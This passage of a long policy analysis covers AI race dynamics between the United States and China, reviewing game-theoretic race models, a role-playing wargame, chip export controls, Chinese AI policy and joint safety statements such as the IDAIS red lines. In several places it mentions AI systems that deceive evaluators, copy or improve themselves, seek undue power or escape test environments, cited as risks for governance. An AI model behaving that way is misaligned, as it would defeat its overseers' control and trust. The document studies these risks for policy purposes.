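The result changes if teams know how capable they are. Suppose they also know each other's capabilities, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the next. The team behind can overtake only by being more than 0.3 less safe than the leader. At enmity 1 it will do that whenever its AI would have any chance of working, so the leader can be no safer than 0.3 if it wants to stay ahead. At enmity 0.6 the team behind would rather let a fairly careful leader win than build a very dangerous AI itself, so the leader's safety can rise to 0.5. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

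If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks and the strong ones can afford to be careful. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
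| Five teams, enmity 0.6 | 67% | 75% | 72% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. The effect of knowing about rivals, rather than only about oneself, depends on the race. In the table, it never raises the risk. But if ability counts twice as much (μ = 2), two teams at enmity 1 face a 33% risk when each knows only its own ability and 42% when each also knows the other's. A winner that knows only its own ability takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. A winner that also knows its rivals' abilities takes risks whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often.

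Oddly, in the private case, two teams with almost no enmity would still face a risk of about one in three. A team that slows down to be careful may only let a weaker, less careful team win. Distrust of a rival's competence can therefore keep teams racing even when neither minds losing much.

Adding teams raises the risk when teams know either nothing about anyone's ability or everything about everyone's. When each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can lower the risk if ability matters a lot, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and directing research towards methods where skimping on safety saves little time. They also note that secrecy might help in some races but makes trust harder to build.

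They defended the case of total ignorance as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That defence is much weaker now because AI companies publish their models' scores on the same tests, which gives rivals a fair idea of who is ahead.

### How luck changes the value of information

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is higher by some gap wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 6, a state that is level with its rival and then cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. As m grows without limit, the model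 approaches the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is good for rivals to know each other's capabilities. If two states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that. An earlier abstract of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states that the 2013 warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high.

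They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states become less careful. Caution protects everyone but slows down only the state that exercises it, so each state relies more on the other to be careful. This seems to fit AI better than the original assumption, since companies in both countries train and release powerful systems long before anybody has won.

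Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In their view, secrecy made the race worse because a state that knew the true gap would have had less reason to rush.

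The dates do not fit that reading well. The Americans learned the truth in 1961 and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came afterward. The other cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit better. The United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was slightly behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But they offer these cases as illustrations, and a few chosen examples could not test the model.

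### When a lead makes the race safer

In the 2013 model, a lead that everyone knows about always helps, because the leader can trade it for safety. The later American case for staying ahead of China relies on the same idea. But a real competitor that is behind may have a good response, which the model rules out once the leader has chosen its safety level correctly.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state either deploys what it has or waits to understand the technology better. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning now, but also the highest chance of a disaster that hurts both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

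Whether a gap or a tie is safer then depends on the state that is one step behind. If it can tolerate losing, or if its cruder technology is unlikely to work, it waits. A wide gap is then safer than a tie, because the danger comes when that state catches up and starts to compete. If it is desperate not to lose and its cruder technology might work, it deploys at once. A tie is then safer, because a state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

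A large lead therefore makes the race safer if the laggard gives up, but more dangerous if it gambles. The case for widening the American lead depends on which of these China would do. Greater hostility makes the gamble more likely, so a policy that widened the lead and increased hostility could make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues think that outsiders may do better to reduce hostility than to help the laggard catch up. In their model, reducing hostility never raises the risk.

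They also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one worked example, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk above about 20%, both states hold off for now. If engineers bring the risk down to just under 17%, both deploy immediately, and the total danger goes up. Similarly, drivers with better brakes may brake later. The effect disappears when the improvement is large enough, or when states were already deploying their most dangerous versions. So safety research is most likely to backfire when only fear of the technology is holding governments back.

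A lead can also give the leader something to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered help with civilian nuclear power to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. But when the prize for winning is high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is moderate.

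### Models in which states can pause

All these models let states choose how careful to be. Several newer ones ask when a state would stop altogether.

The most pessimistic answer comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Economists normally expect investors to wait when a mistake would be very costly, but this reasoning fails when rivals would share the disaster. Suppose that going first is worth V, coming second is worth L, and either way there is a probability p of a disaster that does damage D. Going first is then worth V − pD overall, and coming second is worth L − pD. The difference is V − L, which doesn't depend on p or D, so the risk of disaster, however severe, gives neither side a reason to let the other go first.

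The algebra is correct, but it assumes that somebody will go ahead and that the risk is the same whoever does. If one state's restraint makes the other's more likely, or if a careful builder faces a smaller p than a careless one, the calculation must include the disaster again. The example of the American leaders had the same weakness.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins while pausing causes none, but pausing makes it less likely to win. If the states are equal and luck plays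 only a small part, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The weight that Roussel and colleagues give to catastrophe is equivalent to enmity in the 2013 model, although they present it as a departure from that model. They set a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at −C. Measured from a win, losing is then W/(1 + C) times as bad as a catastrophe, and this ratio is what e stands for. Converted to e, their formulas give the results below. In the right-hand column, one state has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both behaved alike.

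| How bad losing is, as a share of a catastrophe | Two equal states | A clear leader and a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Above 43% | Both race | Both race |
| 39% to 43% | Both race | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 22% to 39% | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 10% to 22% | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Below 10% | Both pause | Both pause |

Where equal states may either both race or both pause, they face a trust dilemma. Above 39%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would not help them.

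A clear lead removes the trust problem, since the leader's choice no longer depends on what it expects the laggard to do. But the laggard is then tempted to race, because racing against a leader that has paused can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A government in the lead may therefore be right to pause and still see its rival carry on, as opponents of a one-sided pause predict.

These percentages are not estimates for the United States and China. If luck counts for twice as much, the two thresholds for equal states move from 39% and 10% to 57% and 32%, which makes pausing much easier. Roussel and colleagues describe luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so the number actually measures uncertainty about who will win. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker and assume that the race ends with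 the first winner, and they name both as limitations.

They argue that fear of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and government measures, mostly from 2023 and 2024. These are evidence of concern among researchers and the public, but weaker evidence of what the few people who would decide on a pause think. The table depends on those people's view of the relative harm.

The American research organisation RAND has also published models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) takes into account the profits that states earn on the way to AGI and their beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. These profits matter because a state that pauses gives them up for certain, whereas catastrophe is only a possibility. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) works through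 a series of games and finally adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

The models differ less than their conclusions suggest. In nearly all of them, racing is the better choice when losing is almost as bad as catastrophe, and restraint is better when losing is much less bad. The models don't determine how bad losing is relative to catastrophe, which depends on what American and Chinese leaders each think the other country's dominance would be like.

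### What people do when they play the states

Games with human players can include theft, bluffing and elections, which the equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and decide what AI research to pursue, and can keep some of this secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

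Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, but five held at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. The groups came from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among other places. In at least ten sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so.

The players usually raced. Companies told governments that safety was important but then neglected it themselves. Chinese companies worked closely with the Chinese government, while American ones often acted without their government's knowledge. Teams stole AI models or research secrets from one another in almost every game, so a team could lose its lead in a single turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When the facilitator secretly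 asked each party to such an agreement whether it would comply, at least one usually cheated.

Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. This coordination worked best when players started building trust early and agreed on strict verification. Some groups paused before they reached the most advanced AI, which often helped. But no team that was ready to deploy that AI delayed because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game.

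The games are weak evidence about real states, for reasons that Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the results of the players' actions and helped write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the others. The paper rarely gives counts, so "quite a few" could mean five games or fifteen. The facilitators also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments that did not act early, so slow governments are partly a product of the rules.

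The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. The facilitators noticed that players acting as China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States, and over the years they became more accepting of the idea that China might win. These observations are some evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government, but very little evidence about the government itself.

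The refusal to delay is harder to dismiss. Ignorance can't explain it, because so many of the players already knew and worried about the dangers of AI. The low stakes might explain it, since a player who gambled with humanity on the last turn and lost suffered no real harm.

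## From 2017: how far the United States and China are racing, and for what

In the models and games, all the players want the same prize, but it is not clear that the United States and China do. If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, the United States is taking risks to win a race that China has not entered, and may prompt China to start. If China is trying but keeping quiet about it, an American government that relaxed would be taking a bigger risk than it realised.

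### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. American companies soon used these fears to their advantage. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the United States to fall behind Chinese competitors.

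In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready for the competition. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea of restricting computing power began as a way to stop anyone from misusing AI, and its supporters narrowed it to China around 2021 and 2022.

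The controls apply to chips above certain performance thresholds, so the chip designer Nvidia made weaker chips for the Chinese market. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) records that the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models. Washington changed the thresholds in 2023 and added more equipment and companies to its lists in 2024. In April 2025 it banned the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply, but reversed the ban after Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Phenomenal World (2025). By then the Trump administration had withdrawn a Biden rule meant to keep Chinese firms from using restricted chips in other countries.

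Phenomenal World considers US export controls on chips at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, replies that Beijing has been paying for a domestic chip industry since 2014. The controls therefore did not start China's chip drive, but they may have accelerated it. In May 2024 China announced a third state chip fund worth $47.5 billion. It has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes both steps as retaliation. In chips, at least, each side responds to the other as the security dilemma predicts.

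### What Washington wants to win

Under Biden, several officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. In January 2025 Axios reported that senior officials had privately said every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a commission that advises Congress on China had already proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

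Trump's officials kept the word "race" but mostly changed the goal. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If the goal is AGI, selling chips to China helps a competitor, but if the goal is market share, refusing to sell them gives Chinese customers a reason to build their own. The 2025 shifts in export policy make more sense as the result of a dispute between these two views than as a response to anything China did.

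Lawfare objects that competition in AI has no finish line, because military capabilities keep accumulating and the knowledge behind them leaks. That is true of most AI, but people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage believe there is a finish line, and they worry about China because they assume it is heading for the same one.

Official names are a poor guide to American aims. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An American government document on "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a customer-service chatbot.

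### Is China trying to build superintelligence first?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the supposed race for a decisive advantage is largely an American story that could be self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that people outside the West hardly ever tell the stronger versions of this story.

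Chinese plans give him some support. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive strategy for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It promotes the adoption of AI in industry after industry, chiefly to raise growth and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Yet in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Translation may explain the disagreement. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the phrase could refer either to a machine that matches skilled humans or to a model with many uses.

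China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. President Xi (2026) made the same three comparisons in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Transformer takes such comparisons as a sign that Chinese policymakers see AI as a tool for the whole economy, while Americans see something closer to a nuclear weapon. But steam helped make Britain the strongest power of the nineteenth century, so the comparison also suggests that AI could increase a country's power over others.

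AI spending is a better guide than official wording to how hard each country is racing. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no Chinese equivalent of the American boom in data centres.

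But a competitor that is short of chips can look like one that isn't trying. Hudson Institute, which wants strict export controls, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think that true AGI needs a body and must interact with the physical world, including Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Someone who believes that could want AGI badly and still see little point in building the largest possible data centre for language models.

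The government's use of the chips China already has is more revealing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the American total, and argued that the important question was whether it could concentrate enough of them. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to do so. Scarcity would be more reason to pool the chips, so a shortage doesn't explain this. The lack of such an effort is the best evidence that Beijing has not organised a crash programme, although it still could.

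The evidence that China is racing, or soon will be, comes mainly from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that the Chinese government is racing, cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's Tang Jie have recently spoken in public about AGI, emphasizing safety evaluations and responsible deployment. Their companies are also narrowing the gap with American ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

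The Chinese state is also investing heavily. Besides the chip funds, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a one-trillion-yuan investment plan by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing clearly considers AI strategic, but a government with an ambitious industrial policy and no interest in superintelligence might do the same.

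Lu Chuanying's own account does not fully match either camp's view. In Lu's description, the United States pursues AGI by concentrating resources on a few companies' models, while China builds computing networks and spreads AI applications through the economy, expecting general abilities to accumulate along the way. Lu presents both paths as rational responses to the same uncertainty. If Lu is right, China has not ruled out AGI, but its strategy does not depend entirely on reaching it first.

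| What the two sides compete for | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | The stated aim of leading companies; officials disagree | The stated aim of some companies; the state is exploring |
| Chips | Keep the lead and limit China's access | Build a domestic industry |
| Military AI | An "AI-first" force | An "intelligentized" army |
| Customers and standards abroad | Export the American technology stack | Offer open models, training and a new international organisation |

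The two states clearly compete in the last three rows, but there is little evidence of a race between governments in the first. The other three contests still add to the common threat, because armies and industries that want better AI pay for research that also brings AGI closer. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, fears that in military AI the two countries could "win the race but lose security".

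We can't infer from any of this what Beijing would do if it thought the United States was about to succeed. Werner points out that Chinese leaders also hear American companies say the loser will face permanent subjugation, and that anyone who believes the warning has every reason to start racing. There is a little evidence that such talk has an effect. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". That month, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, according to Samm Sacks, an American scholar who was there and told Transformer about the remark. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

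### How Chinese officials and experts describe the danger

In the July 2026 speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is Xi's first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. She doubts that he means quite the same thing as Western safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's leading theory journal treated human control as including preserving human judgment and power, which is closer to preventing a gradual loss of influence than to preventing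 an AI from escaping.

In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attributes the timing to Chinese companies' progress. Beijing treated the dangers of the most capable models as distant while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese companies are approaching the frontier, their government has more reason to take an interest in those dangers, and to show foreign customers that it does. If she is right, the progress that makes China a more serious rival also gives the two governments more shared concerns.

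Chinese technical standards are more specific than the speeches. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, told companies to be cautious with models able to deceive people or to copy or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote this requirement, but also show that the committee counts text inciting "subversion of state power" among the main security risks. The committee's newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* stresses that this framework is guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Officials can inspect how such a company trained its model, but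 no outside evaluator has a right to stay in the laboratory during training. The rules therefore suit a chatbot sold to the public much better than a dangerous model used only inside a company.

Some Chinese officials and scientists go further than the standards do. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Yao, the Turing Award winner, has said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by MIRI, an institute campaigning for a halt to superintelligence. Wasil and Durgin also searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks. Such collections show that prominent people in China can say these things publicly despite heavy censorship, but not how many people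 agree.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, has some of the most practical ideas. In a September 2026 article, Liu Chong, one of its centre directors, proposed that the United States and China first agree on a shared vocabulary of risk. The South Korean correspondent Choi Heon-gyu summarises the article in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu wants common answers to questions such as how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk means developers should slow or stop training. The two countries would not have to share core technology or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu would rather have a system that adjusts as risks change than fixed red lines, because the technology moves too fast for anyone to draw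 a clear boundary between safe and unsafe.

Li Yan, who heads another institute at CICIR, accepts the premise of a common threat almost word for word. In *從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li writes that all humanity would suffer from any serious AI accident and that a single country has almost no room for trial and error. Li would still allow benign competition, in which each side innovates without cutting off the other's supplies, limits military uses, keeps crisis channels open and accepts international rules. Li is more willing than Liu to draw red lines, so even two experts at state-linked CICIR do not represent a single Chinese position.

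Chinese state media present the danger with a political slant. In October 2026 CCTV News said that the threat from AI was comparable to that of nuclear weapons in several respects, and illustrated it with American failures, including a military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. A viewer could easily conclude that the common threat comes from the United States.

### Why Beijing wants talks but not a slowdown

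Beijing's resistance to a slowdown shows mainly in what its leaders don't ask for. Xi called for a global framework "at an early date" but not for a pause, and he wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", evidently a reference to American restrictions on technology. Xi thinks cooperation on safety belongs with free access to technology, but American governments have tried to offer cooperation while withholding access.

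A slowdown would also affect the two countries unequally. If both stopped tomorrow, the United States would keep its lead while China would still be short of chips. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on experience as an American diplomat to suggest that Chinese leaders may see a proposed pause as a covert way to contain their country. Kimmel compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating limits while it has fewer weapons. The Soviet Union made the same complaint in 1946 about the Baruch Plan, which would have required it to accept inspections before the United States disarmed. A government can refuse to freeze the race because it is behind, even if it sincerely fears the technology.

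Talks, by contrast, require little of China. They give it recognition as an equal, may help to soften the controls and could prevent an accident from turning into a war. Xiao Qian stresses the danger of accidents in *Beyond the AI Race*. When an AI system malfunctions, the other side may mistake the failure for a deliberate attack and have very little time to check. Xiao therefore wants to manage shared risks separately from competition over capabilities. An article in China-US Focus explains why Chinese policymakers might accept such a narrow approach. They often see deep cooperation on sensitive technology as not worth the risk when trust is so low, but a shared understanding of risk does not require much trust.

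Requests are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of sincerity, and China's conduct is mixed. During the spy-balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on the two countries' crisis line. In a September 2026 article published by Tsinghua CISS, Xiao's research centre, Xiao concedes that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new AI talks. China also continues to encourage companies to publish their models for anyone to download, although nobody can withdraw such a model if it proves dangerous. Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing may restrict access to some of them. A restriction would be a stronger sign of concern than a speech because China would have to give something up, but she notes that the motive could equally be to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

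### What would remain if the states stopped competing

The historian Ferguson (2026) counts two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The race between companies is much easier to see. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the heads of American AI companies often say China leaves them no choice, though the strongest pressure on them since the release of ChatGPT seems to have come from one another.

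AI companies and their investors have an interest in warning about Chinese competition. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

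But a self-interested warning can be true, and the companies' interests differ. Anthropic wants tight export controls, while Nvidia, which loses sales because of them, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both present their preferred policy as the way to beat China. So many companies make this argument because it is useful to them, but its usefulness is not evidence of whether China is racing. It also doesn't explain every change of mind. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes, and he later became a prominent supporter of staying ahead of China.

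If Washington and Beijing stopped competing tomorrow, most of the money going into AI would keep flowing. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Those companies would still want to release the best model before their competitors did, and so would DeepSeek and Alibaba.

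Such a race could be very dangerous even without national hatred. In the 2013 model's table of risks, five teams that consider losing 60% as bad as a catastrophe are always in more danger than two teams that consider losing equally bad. Companies may mind losing less than that, since bankruptcy is not as bad as death, but the people who run them sometimes talk as if it were.

A government can impose the same safety rules on all its companies, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by being careful. No authority can do this for two great powers, and each government's fear of the other makes it reluctant to regulate even its own companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both American parties on the need to beat China and concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI. It finds a comparable, though not identical,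 pressure in Beijing.

State rivalry therefore seems to matter more as a reason not to restrain the race than as its source. Ending the rivalry would not guarantee restraint, because several of Trump's advisers also doubt that AGI is near and have close ties to the industry. American companies would also complain, with some justification, that strict rules at home would lose them customers to Chinese firms. The two governments would still have to coordinate their rules, but they would be negotiating over lost sales instead of national survival, and countries routinely settle commercial disputes.

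## 2023 and 2024: the first joint statements on extreme AI risk, and what rivals can share

The two governments would have to accept that they face the same danger before they could coordinate their safety rules. They first jointly acknowledged it in November 2023, some months after scientists and company heads urged the world to take it seriously.

### From one sentence to a declaration

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word Statement on AI Risk. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

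The signatories made no commitments. They didn't mention rivalry between states or say whether anyone should slow down, which helps to explain why people who disagreed about both could sign. The researcher Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people warning about AI had put billions of dollars into the companies building it. Her objection is a reason to question the executives' motives, but it applies much less to the more than 100 AI professors who also signed. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wrote that his government was looking "very carefully" at the statement. In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

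The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed problems of control among the possible causes. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own safety policies and meet again in 2024. But they set no limit on any model, and each country remained free to follow its "national circumstances". They also left out military AI and competition between states, so the United States and China had agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that their rivalry made one more likely.

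According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group made plans on the summit's second day to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The group included ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies, but not China.

The Bletchley summit led to a scientific report, the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*, and China and the United States were among the 30 countries behind it. But when governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, they left China out, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The American commitment then weakened. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) records that the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit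 in February 2025, and that Washington dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

### What the scientists agreed

Scientists could go further than governments because their signatures bound nobody else. In October 2023 Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In Beijing the following March, participants from China and the West agreed on five red lines, which they published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

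- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

They also wanted governments to register the largest training runs and deny market access to countries whose rules fell short, and they wanted AI developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. These demands were much heavier than the Bletchley promises, which required almost nothing. But the red lines themselves are too vague for a company to know when to stop, because they don't specify how much power is "undue" or how much help with a weapon is "substantial". The scientists knew that somebody still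 had to turn the lines into tests. At a later meeting in Venice, they proposed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that developers be required to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines.

The scientists presented the Beijing list to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes the officials as enthusiastic, but their enthusiasm does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

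By their fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the participants were worried about a more immediate danger. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They asked governments to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Diplomats can agree on this more easily than on loss of control, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to have such tools and neither has to believe that a superintelligence might disobey humans.

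### Geneva and Lima

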